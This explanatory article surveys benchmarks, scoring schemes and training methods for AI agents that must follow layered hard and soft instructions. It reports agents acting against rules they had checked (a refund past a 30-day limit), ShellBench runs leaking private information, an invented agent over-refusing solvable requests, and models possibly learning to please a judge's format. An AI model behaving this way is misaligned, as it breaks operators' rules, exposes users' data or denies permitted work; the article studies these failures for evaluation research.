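Coding agents often take instructions from several sources. The company behind the coding tool writes a system prompt, the user asks for a change, and files in the repository (the project's folder of code) contain rules for anyone who edits it. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 217 tasks of this kind, with an average of 33 yes-or-no checks per task.

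Claude Opus 4.5 passed 86% of the checks on an average task, but all of them on only 28% of tasks. The other models passed 80% to 84% of the checks on average, and all of them on 10% to 18% of tasks. With 33 checks per task, Claude's failures must have clustered in certain tasks, as GPT-5.2's did in WorldTravel.

These scores measure whether agents can follow many rules throughout a long task. Ding and colleagues made sure that the rules in the main benchmark never conflict, so the scores don't show which rules agents put first. To study that, they built a separate set of 32 tasks, each with one deliberate conflict.

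*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests conflicts directly by giving each instruction a numbered rank. Rank 1 has the most authority, and a task can have up to 12 ranks. An invented example with four instructions shows how the ranks work.

| Instruction | Rank | Should the agent follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indent with four spaces | 3 | Yes |
| Indent with two spaces | 7 | No |
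| Indent with tabs | 9 | No |
| Use single quotes | 12 | Yes |

The instruction about quotes has the lowest rank, but the agent must still follow it because nothing conflicts with it. An agent that treated low-ranked instructions as optional would fail, because rank measures an instruction's authority, not how binding it is.

The best models passed fewer than half of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. To pass, a model has to satisfy every instruction that still applies, and in about half of the tasks that means nearly 13 instructions on average. A model that followed each instruction 93% of the time would satisfy all 13 in about 39% of cases, even if it never confused the ranks. But ranking also seems to cause some of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of ranks without increasing the number of instructions to follow, scores fell. The scores of GPT-5.4 and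 Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by more than 8% when only the way the ranks were written changed.

*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests agents on following long company rulebooks. The best configuration passed 36.2% of trials. Agents sometimes ran a check that the rulebook required and then acted against its result. Suppose a rulebook allows refunds for 30 days, and an agent looks up a purchase, sees that it is 41 days old and refunds it anyway. The agent had found both the rule and the relevant fact, so it didn't break the rule because it searched poorly or failed to ask a question.

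### When should an agent ask?

An agent should ask whether a condition is binding only if the answer could change what it does. Suppose the traveller in the original hotel example ranks their wishes in the same order, but the agent suspects that one wish may be a hard requirement. The agent can work out the best room under each reading and ask only if the rooms differ.

| Uncertain condition | Best room if it is hard | Best room if it is soft | Worth asking? |
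|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Room A | Room A | No |
| Sea view | Room B | Room A | Yes |
| Free cancellation | Room B | Room A | Yes |

The agent can fill in this table only after it has seen the rooms, so it has reason to search before asking. GPT-5.4 typically asked its first question 6% of the way through a shopping task, before it could know which answers would matter. Claude Opus 4.6 waited until about halfway when it asked at all. Claude found the right product more often, but it also searched more than twice as much as GPT-5.4, so the comparison does not prove that asking later is better.

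Context can make a question unnecessary. The shopper is lactose intolerant, so "dairy-free" is a hard requirement and asking about it would waste their time. The scenario doesn't explain why they want a non-GMO powder, so the agent should look for a non-GMO option that also meets their other requests, and ask only if there isn't one.

People also lose patience with questions. In *RealWorldShop*, simulated customers who were impatient, sceptical or in a hurry gave up on 27% to 32% of conversations, while more tolerant customers gave up on 12% to 19%. Like an extra search, a question is worthwhile only if its expected benefit outweighs the inconvenience. If guessing carries a 10% chance of wasting $100 on a non-refundable room, it costs $10 on average, which is more than most people would pay to avoid one short question. If the traveller can cancel for free, a wrong guess does little harm,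 so the agent can book the room and say what it assumed.

The agent also has to ask someone who can change the condition. A traveller can say whether a sea view is essential, but usually can't waive an employer's price limit. In the retail conversation, the agent asked the customer to choose between two changes when it should have reread the company's policy, which allowed both.

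## How should the results be combined into a score?

Suppose a traveller has two hard requirements and three soft preferences for a room. One agent books a room that meets both requirements but none of the preferences, which is two of the five conditions. Another books a room that meets one requirement and all three preferences, which is four of the five. A plain average gives the second agent twice the first agent's score, although the traveller cannot accept its room.

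A gated score gives credit for preferences only if the answer meets every hard requirement. Under this score, the second agent keeps credit only for the one requirement it met, which reverses the ranking.

| Scoring method | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40% | 80% |
| Gated score | 40% | 20% |
| Strict pass, hard requirements only | Pass | Fail |
| Strict pass, all five conditions | Fail | Fail |
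| Weighted, each hard requirement counts as 2 preferences | 57% | 71% |
| Weighted, each hard requirement counts as 4 preferences | 73% | 64% |

Whether an agent gets a strict pass depends on which conditions are on the list. If the list includes all five, every preference counts as a hard requirement, and the result no longer shows which agent booked a usable room.

A priority-weighted score ranks the two agents correctly only if a hard requirement counts for more than all three preferences together. Jiang and colleagues give this condition for adding requirements and preferences in one sum. If a hard requirement counts for exactly as much as three preferences, the agents tie. If it counts for as much as four, the second agent still gets 64% for a room the traveller cannot use.

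Gated scores can also be unfair. If a designer multiplies the gate (1 or 0) by the share of preferences met, both agents score zero, so meeting the hard requirements has to earn some credit by itself. And if no acceptable room offered any of the three extras, the first agent found the best answer available and deserves full marks, not 40%. The designer has to know what the best acceptable candidate offered to score preferences fairly.

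### A measure that depends on priority

*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 1,000 Chinese requests, mostly for written text. Annotators split each request into conditions and marked each condition primary or secondary. In the formulas, *m* is the number of requests, *n*ᵢ is the number of conditions in request *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the response meets condition *j* and 0 otherwise.

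| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) | (1/*m*) Σᵢ (1/*n*ᵢ) Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ |
| Instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) | The share of requests for which every *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 |
| Priority satisfaction rate (PSR) | The share of requests for which the response meets every primary condition and 0.5 + 0.5*A* > 0.8 |

*A* is the share of secondary conditions met, so a response passes the third measure if it meets all the primary conditions and more than 60% of the secondary ones. Zhang and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold based on how satisfied users said they were.

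Their worked example asks for an introduction to two language models and has one primary condition and three secondary ones.

| Response | CSR | ISR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misses one secondary condition | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Misses two secondary conditions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses only the primary condition | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth responses each miss one condition, and only PSR tells them apart.

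PSR still differs from the rule for hard requirements and soft preferences, because a response fails if it misses too many secondary conditions. In the original hotel example, Room A was the right answer under strict priority order, but it has only one of the three extras. It would score 0.67 and fail, while Room B would score 0.83 and pass. This matters less for written text, where a writer can usually meet every condition at once.

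The annotators also set the priorities themselves instead of taking them from the user's wording. One request is for an overview of a news event in fewer than 500 words. The annotators marked the subject matter as primary and the word limit as secondary, although the user stated both as plain instructions. Zhang and colleagues give no rule for deciding which conditions are primary. PSR therefore shows whether models meet the conditions annotators considered most important, and a user with a strict word limit might disagree with the annotators.

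Using priorities changed the order of some models with similar scores, but DeepSeek-R1 stayed first.

| Model | CSR (%) | ISR (%) | PSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.3 | 58.1 | 67.2 |
| ERNIE 4 Turbo | 85.1 | 56.1 | 69.0 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swapped places, but a difference of half a point is only five requests. Baidu's ERNIE 4 Turbo went from 20 requests behind GPT-4 Turbo to 18 ahead. This change is larger, but chance could explain differences of this size.

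### Constraints that govern other constraints

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, with an average of 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints per instruction. It reports the share of constraints that models satisfy and the share of instructions that they follow completely. OpenAI's o1-mini satisfied the most constraints (59.8%), while QwQ-32B completely followed the most instructions (27.2%).

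CFBench and AgentIF both report the share of conditions a model meets, called CSR, but they calculate it differently. Suppose a model meets both conditions in one request and five of the ten in another. CFBench averages the rates for the two requests, which gives 75%. AgentIF pools all 12 conditions, which gives 58%, so requests with more conditions count for more.

About a quarter of AgentIF's instructions contain what Qi and colleagues call meta constraints, constraints that govern other constraints instead of the answer itself.

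| Type | What it does | Example for a booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Tells the model to follow one particular constraint | "If the traveller supplies a template, use only that template." |
| Detailing | Adds to an existing constraint | "The price you quote must also include tax." |
| Prioritization | Ranks constraints against each other | "If price and location conflict, price comes first." |

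The rule that hard requirements come before soft preferences is a meta constraint of the third type. Models generally did worst on selection, possibly because the meta constraint conflicts with the constraints it overrides.

Such conflicts also complicate scoring. Suppose a company's instructions say to quote prices in euros, but also say that the traveller's choice of currency takes precedence. If the traveller asks for dollars, a correct answer breaks the first instruction, and a strict score that counts every instruction would mark it wrong. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a strict rate that includes low-priority items even when a higher-priority item overrides them. Claude Opus 4.8 failed at least one item on 81% of tasks, but it may have been right to skip some of those items.

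The published scores for CFBench and AgentIF cover models from 2025 or earlier. *Instruction Capacity* (October 2026), a study of how models perform as instructions accumulate, still gives AgentIF's best result as under 30%. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison for newer models. On its tasks with program-checked format rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every rule in 48.4% of tasks. The average for 14 models was 25.1%, even though each task has only one to three rules.

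### Why strict pass rates fall so quickly

If an agent meets each of ten conditions 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it meets all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

| Success on each condition | All 5 | All 10 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Unless errors on different conditions are assumed to be independent, an agent that meets each of ten conditions in 95% of its answers could meet all ten in anywhere from 50% to 95% of them. The rate is 95% if all the errors fall in the same answers, and 50% if no answer contains more than one error.

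In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same instructions. If o1-mini's errors were independent, its 59.8% success rate per constraint would mean that it follows an instruction with 12 constraints completely about 0.2% of the time. It followed 26.9% of AgentIF's instructions completely. Some instructions have fewer constraints, and some constraints apply only in certain conditions, but even with six constraints, independent errors would give a rate below 5%.

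Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. For most models, the pass rate with three constraints was about a third of the pass rate with one. A model that passes 41% of single-constraint tasks would therefore pass about 14% of those with three, compared with 7% if its chances of meeting each constraint were independent. However, the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model could solve in eight tries, which probably removed many of the hardest combinations.

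Conflicts between conditions can instead spread errors across more tasks. If central hotels are expensive, an agent that meets the location requirement is more likely to break the budget, so its strict pass rate may be lower than it would be if errors were independent.

The share of instructions a model follows completely can't be calculated from the share of individual constraints it satisfies, so a test needs to report both. On AgentIF, DeepSeek-R1 satisfied more constraints than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57.9% against 56.6%) but followed fewer instructions completely (22.2% against 24.9%).

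### Scores that cover only the successes

Some tests score preferences only in answers that meet every hard requirement. A smoking room then gets no credit for its sea view if the user required a non-smoking one, but the score may rest on very few answers. In *WorldTravel*, the benchmark of tightly timed city trips, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced only two feasible plans in 150 trips when working from screenshots. Those plans met 60% of the soft constraints, but a third feasible plan could have moved the score to anywhere between 40% and 73%.

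The last column below shows the average share of soft constraints met if every infeasible plan counts as zero.

| Model, from screenshots | Feasible plans out of 150 | Soft constraints met in feasible plans | Soft constraints met over all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 76.8% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 77.6% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 80.4% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 75.0% | 2.0% |
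| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 60.0% | 0.8% |

The two percentage columns rank the top three models in opposite orders. Gemini 3 Pro looks best at meeting preferences if we ignore its failures, but its 12 feasible plans may come from easier trips than GPT-5.2's 29. Comparing the models only on trips that both solved would remove this problem, if enough such trips exist. The last column also avoids the problem, but it mostly repeats the feasibility rate. The simplest remedy is to print the number of feasible plans beside the percentage.

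An agent can also affect which checks apply to it. AgentIF leaves out a conditional constraint if its condition never arises. That is reasonable, but some conditions depend on the model's own answer. For example, if a rule applies only to answers that use Markdown formatting, a model that writes plain text faces fewer checks.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Many tests give a plan separate scores for categories such as budget, schedule and lodging. An arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number, so a high score in one category can make up for a low score in another. A geometric mean multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, which penalizes uneven results. The table compares the two means on three invented plans.

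| | Budget | Schedule | Lodging | Activities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Plan 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Plan 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean ranks Plan 2 first, while the geometric mean ranks Plan 1 first and gives Plan 3 a zero. This makes the geometric mean useful for hard requirements but unsuitable for preferences, because a plan that fails one category of preferences would also score zero. If every category is pass or fail, the geometric mean is 1 when all pass and 0 otherwise, the same as a strict pass.

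The score also depends on whether the categories are combined before or after averaging across trips. Suppose an agent keeps to the budget on half of its trips and produces a workable schedule only on the other half. Its average is 0.5 in each category, and the geometric mean of the two averages is also 0.5, even though no trip is acceptable. Taking the geometric mean for each trip first, then averaging across trips, gives the correct score of zero.

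*TREK*, the benchmark set in an invented travel world, avoids this problem because its main score counts only fully correct plans. Of the 15 models tested, the median model solved 6.6% of the solvable trips. Scores this low make it hard to tell weak models apart, which is one reason to report category scores as well.

### Correct work that fails a safety check

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking payments. Correctness criteria covered whether the work was right, and safety criteria covered harmful or prohibited steps, such as revealing a private calendar entry in a message to a clinic. Most users would treat keeping such an entry private as a hard requirement, even if they never stated it.

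Of the 53,100 runs, 26,151 met every correctness criterion, and 2,589 of those (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. The other figures in the table can be calculated from the published totals.

| | Passed on safety | Failed on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Met every correctness criterion | 23,562 (44%) | 2,589 (5%) |
| Did not | 21,198 (40%) | 5,751 (11%) |

A score for correctness alone would be 49%, and a score that requires both correctness and safety would be 44%. Neither score measures how often the agents did something unsafe. Gemini 4 Carbon passed almost as often as GPT-6 Astra (58.7% against 62.5%), but it failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of runs, more than twice Astra's 9.4%.

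A safety score on its own can also mislead. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) points out that an agent that fails a task may look safe because it leaks nothing. In two-fifths of the ShellBench runs, the agent passed on safety but did not do the task correctly.

Even two separate rates don't show how often the failures coincide. In *ANCHOR*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the coding tasks and met the full checklist of rules on 19.0%. It must therefore have completed at least 24.6% of the tasks while breaking a rule, but the share could be as high as 43.6%, because it may have followed all the rules only on tasks it did not complete. A table like the one above would give the exact share.

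ShellBench's main score requires a run to meet every criterion. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) defends this standard by noting that one missing requirement can change whether the work is ready to use. But the criteria vary in importance. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that supported its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. Another 331 attempts failed only because the agent did not name the right files. Those attempts got the same mark as one that sent the group to a closed restaurant.

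### Programs and model judges as graders

A rule-based checker suits conditions that depend on clear facts, while a model judge can assess meaning and tone. Some conditions need both.

| Condition | Suitable grader |
|---|---|
| The room costs no more than $300 | A program reads the price |
| The reply explains tactfully why no room is suitable | A model judges the reply |
| The hotel summary has at most 100 words | A model finds the summary and a program counts the words |

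Programs give the same verdict every time, and running them again costs almost nothing. But a badly written rule will also repeat the same error every time. For example, Braille signage alone can satisfy *TREK*'s rule for disabled travellers.

Model judges usually agree with people. Koc and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, with human graders on 278 decisions about single criteria. The judge and the graders agreed on 89.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.75. In CFBench, GPT-4o's PSR verdicts on 100 responses had a kappa of 0.77 with experts' verdicts. When GPT-4o scored the responses directly, kappa was 0.60, which suggests that splitting a request into a checklist makes a judge more reliable.

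The ShellBench judge was less reliable when it reported a safety failure than when it reported a pass. People confirmed 10 of the 17 failures in the sample and 81 of the 84 passes. The overall failure rate may still be about right, because the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out if the sample is typical. The judge marked 6% of all safety criteria as failed. About 2.5 points of that would be false alarms, and the judge would have missed real failures on about 3.4% of all criteria. Many individual runs would therefore have the wrong verdict, even if the overall rate is about right. These estimates are very rough because the sample contained only 17 failures.

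Some of the failures also concern completeness more than harm. One criterion, which 79.5% of submissions failed, requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, so an answer that never mentions the pickup also fails.

Strict scoring magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails one criterion in 50, and its errors are independent, it will fail 15% of perfect answers to a task with eight criteria. Koc and colleagues also had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times, and some of that gap may come from the judge's inconsistency rather than the model's.

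Scores also depend on the choice of judge. Xu and colleagues had three models grade the same responses and found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but barely changed the ranking of models. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare. Small gaps within one test also need caution. For example, the ShellBench judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was one of the tested models and finished 1.1 points behind the leader.

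### The numbers a test should report

A test can distinguish the main failures by separating solvable requests from impossible ones and putting every answer in exactly one category. The table shows two invented agents that each answered 90 of 150 requests correctly.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvable requests** | **100** | **100** |
| Best acceptable candidate | 60 | 45 |
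| Acceptable, but a better one was available | 25 | 10 |
| Breaks a hard requirement | 10 | 5 |
| Says that nothing qualifies | 3 | 35 |
| Invalid output | 2 | 5 |
| **Impossible requests** | **50** | **50** |
| Says that nothing qualifies | 30 | 45 |
| Returns a candidate anyway | 18 | 4 |
| Invalid output | 2 | 1 |

Both agents score 60%, but they need different fixes. The first often settles for a poor choice and recommends rooms when none is suitable. The second refuses more than a third of the requests it could have met.

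The researchers also have to say which check comes first, since an answer with two faults can appear in only one row. Giving counts as well as percentages shows how many answers each rate is based on.

These eight counts don't show whether an agent misread the request, so the researchers also need to repeat the test with gold labels and report the same counts. If most of the second agent's 35 wrong refusals then disappear, that agent was probably treating preferences as hard requirements.

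## Can training or outside checks make agents put hard requirements first?

Training and outside checks both help, but neither removes the risk of misreading the user's request. Training on FTF-Bench, the screenshot benchmark, raised a small model's score from 40% to 56%. A program that searches for a plan meeting every requirement solved 94% of the trips in TravelPlanner, but a similar program solved only 23% of more varied requests written by people. Such programs rely on a language model to translate the user's words into formal requirements, and the model can make mistakes.

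### How FTF-RL trains a model

Ju and colleagues call their method First Things First Reinforcement Learning, or FTF-RL. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For each FTF-Bench item, the model has to write three things in order:

1. A list of the hard requirements and a list of the soft preferences
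2. Its reasoning
3. Its final answer

The model can receive three rewards. The format reward is 1 if it lays out all the parts as instructed. The answer reward is 1 if a model judge decides that the final answer matches the key. The classification reward depends on how well the model sorts the conditions into the two lists.

That last reward uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the conditions the model put on a list that belong there, and recall is the share of the conditions that belong on the list that the model put there. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the two lists' F1 scores.

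Suppose a request has two hard requirements (two guests and non-smoking) and three soft preferences (breakfast, a sea view and free cancellation).

| The model's mistake | F1, hard list | F1, soft list | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists "non-smoking" as soft | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Lists "breakfast" as hard | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lists all five conditions as soft | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

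If the model lists "non-smoking" as soft, its hard list contains only "two guests". That list has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Three of the four entries in the soft list are correct, so its precision is 0.75. Its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.86.

Averaging the scores for the two lists keeps a model from earning a high reward by calling everything a preference. But the two kinds of mistake get almost the same reward. Labelling "non-smoking" a preference scores only 0.04 differently from labelling "breakfast" a requirement, though the first mistake can put the traveller in a smoking room and the second often changes nothing. The classification reward also doesn't depend on the order of the preferences, so the model can learn that order only through the answer reward.

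A method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns the rewards into changes to the model. The model writes five responses to the same item, and GRPO compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group. The result is the response's advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all five responses have the right format and score 0.8 for classification, but only one names the right room. If the rewards are added together, that response gets 2.8 and the others get 1.8. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct response has an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5. Training makes the correct response more likely and the others less likely. If all five get the same reward, the comparison doesn't change the model. Training also penalizes the model for drifting far from its original version.

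### What the training achieved

Ju and colleagues trained several models on a random 90% of FTF-Bench and tested them on the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training for two Qwen2.5-VL models. The item counts are calculated from the percentages. The last column shows the untrained 7B model's results on the same items when it was given gold labels.

| Setting | Items | 3B model | 7B model | Untrained 7B with gold labels |
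|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | 138 | 48.55 → 56.52 | 46.38 → 57.97 | 66.83 |
| Multiple-answer | 163 | 33.13 → 41.10 | 32.52 → 58.90 | 63.17 |
| Unanswerable | 61 | 32.79 → 34.42 | 44.26 → 42.62 | 52.74 |
| All | 362 | 38.95 → 45.85 | 39.78 → 55.80 | 62.81 |

Training raised the 7B model's score by 16 points overall and by 26 points on items with several acceptable candidates. It closed about 70% of the gap between the model's original score and its score with gold labels. But the untrained 32B model scored 69.43% on those items, so a developer could have gained more by switching to the larger model.

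Neither Qwen model clearly learned to recognize impossible requests. The 7B model's drop of 1.64 points and the 3B model's gain each represent a single item. Two LLaVA models each gained about six points on these requests, or fewer than four items.

In an ablation, Ju and colleagues retrained the 7B model with one reward missing at a time.

| Training | FTF-Bench subset | LogicVista | MathVision | InfoQA |
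|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 43.4 | 24.7 | 65.4 |
| All three rewards | 55.8 | 47.4 | 25.7 | 67.8 |
| No classification reward | 52.4 | 44.7 | 24.7 | 60.3 |
| No format reward | 54.5 | 45.8 | 25.1 | 64.5 |
| No answer reward | 48.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 61.2 |

The answer reward mattered most. Without the classification reward, the model still achieved nearly 80% of its gain on FTF-Bench. The classification reward added 3.4 points, or about 12 items, a difference that could be due to chance.

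The last three columns show scores on reasoning tests not used in training. Ju and colleagues take the gains on these tests as evidence that learning to prioritize requirements improves reasoning in general. The InfoQA scores are hard to reconcile with that explanation, because removing any one reward left the model worse on InfoQA than before training, even when the training still rewarded it for sorting requirements and answering correctly.

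Results on two further tests were weaker than the "consistent improvements" that Ju and colleagues describe. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, rose from 40.06% to 40.28%. On AndroidControl, which tests whether a model can operate a phone, the share of matching actions rose from 68% to 72% for typing but fell from 6.0% to 4.5% for scrolling.

### Better ranking, or familiarity with the test?

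The 7B model's gain is harder to interpret because its score before training jumped, without explanation, between the full benchmark and the subset. The scores of two LLaVA models from the training experiments also jumped, but the appendix comparing the two sets of items omits these models.

| Untrained model | Full benchmark | Subset | In the appendix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.05 | 39.78 | Yes |
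| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 19.73 | 39.86 | No |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.28 | 42.93 | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.57 | 69.43 | Yes |
| OpenAI o3 | 79.68 | 81.09 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.75 | 84.91 | Yes |

The three models with large jumps are the ones Ju and colleagues went on to train. They also trained the 3B model, but it has no score on the full benchmark. If the subset were easier, the other models should have improved more, although easy items might help weak models most. The training experiments might also have used a different prompt. Asking a weak model to list the requirements before it answers could raise its score without any training.

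Even if the prompt changed, the 16-point gain can still be real, as long as the tests before and after training used the same prompt. But it would be wrong to say that training raised the model from 21% to 56%, because 19 points of that increase are unexplained, which is more than the gain from training.

The gain may partly reflect familiarity with how the items are built. The same model drafted the training and test items from the same instructions, so both contain the same kind of distractor. A model could learn to avoid the option with the most extras without learning why it is wrong. It could also learn to write answers in a format the judge can read. The format reward rose during training, so some early responses must have been malformed, and fixing them could raise scores on other tests too.

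A fairer test would keep the screenshot and the list of conditions but change which conditions are hard requirements. In the hotel example, if the sea view becomes a requirement and breakfast stays optional, the right answer changes from Room A to Room B, and a model that has learned to rank requirements should change its choice too.

### Training for authority and for checkable rules

Other methods also train models to respect "constraints", but the word has different meanings in different papers. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats an instruction as binding because of who gave it, and ranks the system prompt, usually written by a developer, above the user's request. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to reply with questions and never answer directly, while the user asks for a plain fact.

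A model judge scores each response from 0 to 1 for compliance with the system prompt and, separately, for its benefit to the user. Training aims for the highest average benefit, provided that average compliance is at least 0.7. It combines the two advantages as *A*(user) + λ*A*(system) and updates the weight λ as it goes:

new λ = max(0, λ − η × (average compliance − 0.7))

η controls the step size. If compliance averages 0.6, λ rises and the system prompt counts for more, while at an average of 0.8, λ falls and the user's benefit counts for more. The designer sets the threshold and does not have to guess the right weight.

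Chen and colleagues trained five small models on 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts and tested them on 200 more, half of which contained a conflict. The table gives Llama-3.2-3B's scores on the conflicting half.

| Training | System compliance | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Rewarded only for compliance | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Rewarded only for benefit | 0.50 | 0.66 |
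| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The largest model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 0.60 to 0.70 on compliance and from 0.27 to 0.72 on benefit.

HIPO's threshold applies to an average, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not guarantee that a model will follow an instruction every time. A traveller who cannot sleep in a smoking room needs that guarantee. A model could score 1 on half of its responses and 0.4 on the rest and still meet the threshold. High scores on easy prompts can also make up for low scores on difficult ones. Phi-3 averaged 0.68 when the instructions conflicted and 0.74 when they did not.

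STAIF, Hong and colleagues' method, trains a model first on soft constraints and then on hard ones, where "hard" means checkable by code. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a response that follows every constraint over one that drops half of the soft constraints, one that drops all of them and one that reverses them. In the second stage, the model trains with GRPO, and its reward is the share of code checks it passes.

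Hong and colleagues applied two kinds of training to Qwen2.5-7B with the constraints separated. Its strict score rose from 69.4% to 87.0% on IFEval and from 24.4% to 44.2% on IFBench, two tests of instruction following. The same training applied to all the constraints together produced scores of 84.5% and 41.1%, so separating them added about three points on each test, based on single runs.

The method helped less with priorities. On CFBench's priority satisfaction rate, which requires a response to meet every primary condition, Qwen rose from 56% to 61%. Tulu3-8B rose from 40% to 45%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had already brought it to 46%.

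STAIF's reward also gives partial credit, so a response that passes nine of ten checks scores 0.9 even if failing the tenth makes it useless. A gated reward would give that response zero. But a weak model might fail at least one check in every response, so all of them would score zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal rewards. Hong and colleagues leave a stricter reward to future work.

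### Letting a solver find the plan

Another approach is to have a separate program choose the plan instead of the language model. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a model translate a travel request into steps and then into code that states each requirement formally, for example that the first journey is on day 0 and the last on day 2. The separate program, called a solver, then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints at once, and either finds a plan or proves that none exists.

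This method solved 93.9% of TravelPlanner's test requests. Without a solver, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10%, even when it had all the travel information it needed. Shao and colleagues report 97% for the same method, but that figure may come from a version in which the model first summarizes the request in a fixed format.

When a request is impossible, the solver can also identify the constraints that conflict. In one case, it found that no flight ran from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so the language model searched for other destinations and suggested one. Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for international trips and 12 adapted from TravelPlanner. The suggestions made an average of 81.6% of the requests in one set and 91.7% in the other solvable, but these count as successes only if the user accepts the change.

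Requests in people's own words are much harder. Shao and colleagues' benchmark, ChinaTravel, includes many of them. The table shows how often their search program, which used DeepSeek-V3 to translate the requests, produced a plan that passed every check.

| Requests | DeepSeek's translation | Correct translation supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 300 easy requests written by a model | 52.6% | 74.0% |
| 154 requests from people | 37.0% | 45.4% |
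| 1,000 further requests from people | 23.3% | 31.6% |

Correct translations helped in every set, but most requests from people still failed, partly because the search ran out of time. Shao and colleagues also tried a solver that turns the whole trip into equations. A two-day trip with 22 places and one-hour time slots needed about 600,000 constraints. Within 15 minutes, the solver found plans for 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips.

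An agent should distinguish between a solver that has proved a request impossible and one that has run out of time. If the solver ran out of time, the agent should report that it found no plan in the time available, rather than claim that no plan exists.

Checking a finished plan and asking the language model to repair it worked less well. When Shao and colleagues gave GPT-4o error messages from a checker that had the correct requirements, the model passed only 7% of the easy requests. After three to five rounds, it was fixing at most one error per round, and more attempts helped little.

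### Why a correct solver can approve the wrong plan

A solver guarantees only the requirements it receives. For example, a translation error occurred during the development of *U-Define*, the planning tool in which users state hard and soft constraints. One user's rule was that the cook must get a snack while cooking. In the formulas below, F means "at some point in the plan" and & means "and".

| | Formula | Snack during cooking | Snack after dinner |
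|---|---|---|---|
| What the user meant | F(cooking_active & snack_given) | Pass | Fail |
| What the model wrote | F(snack_given) | Pass | Pass |

A solver using the model's formula could schedule the snack for after dinner and correctly prove that the plan satisfies the formula, even though the plan breaks the user's rule. Similarly, if a translation leaves out "non-smoking", a solver can prove that Room D meets every remaining requirement and rank it first for its extras.

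Such errors are common when people combine conditions in unfamiliar ways. Shao and colleagues found that models structured the formal requirement correctly in 93% of cases when the combination was familiar, but in only 12% when it was new. New combinations made up 84% of the cases. Some requirements also depend on background knowledge. If a parent says the children cannot eat spicy food, the translation has to exclude Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants, even though the parent named neither cuisine.

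Translation is probably easier when requests use regular cues such as "must" and "prefer", as those in Goel and colleagues' test of ASTOR did.

### A formula for conflicting roles

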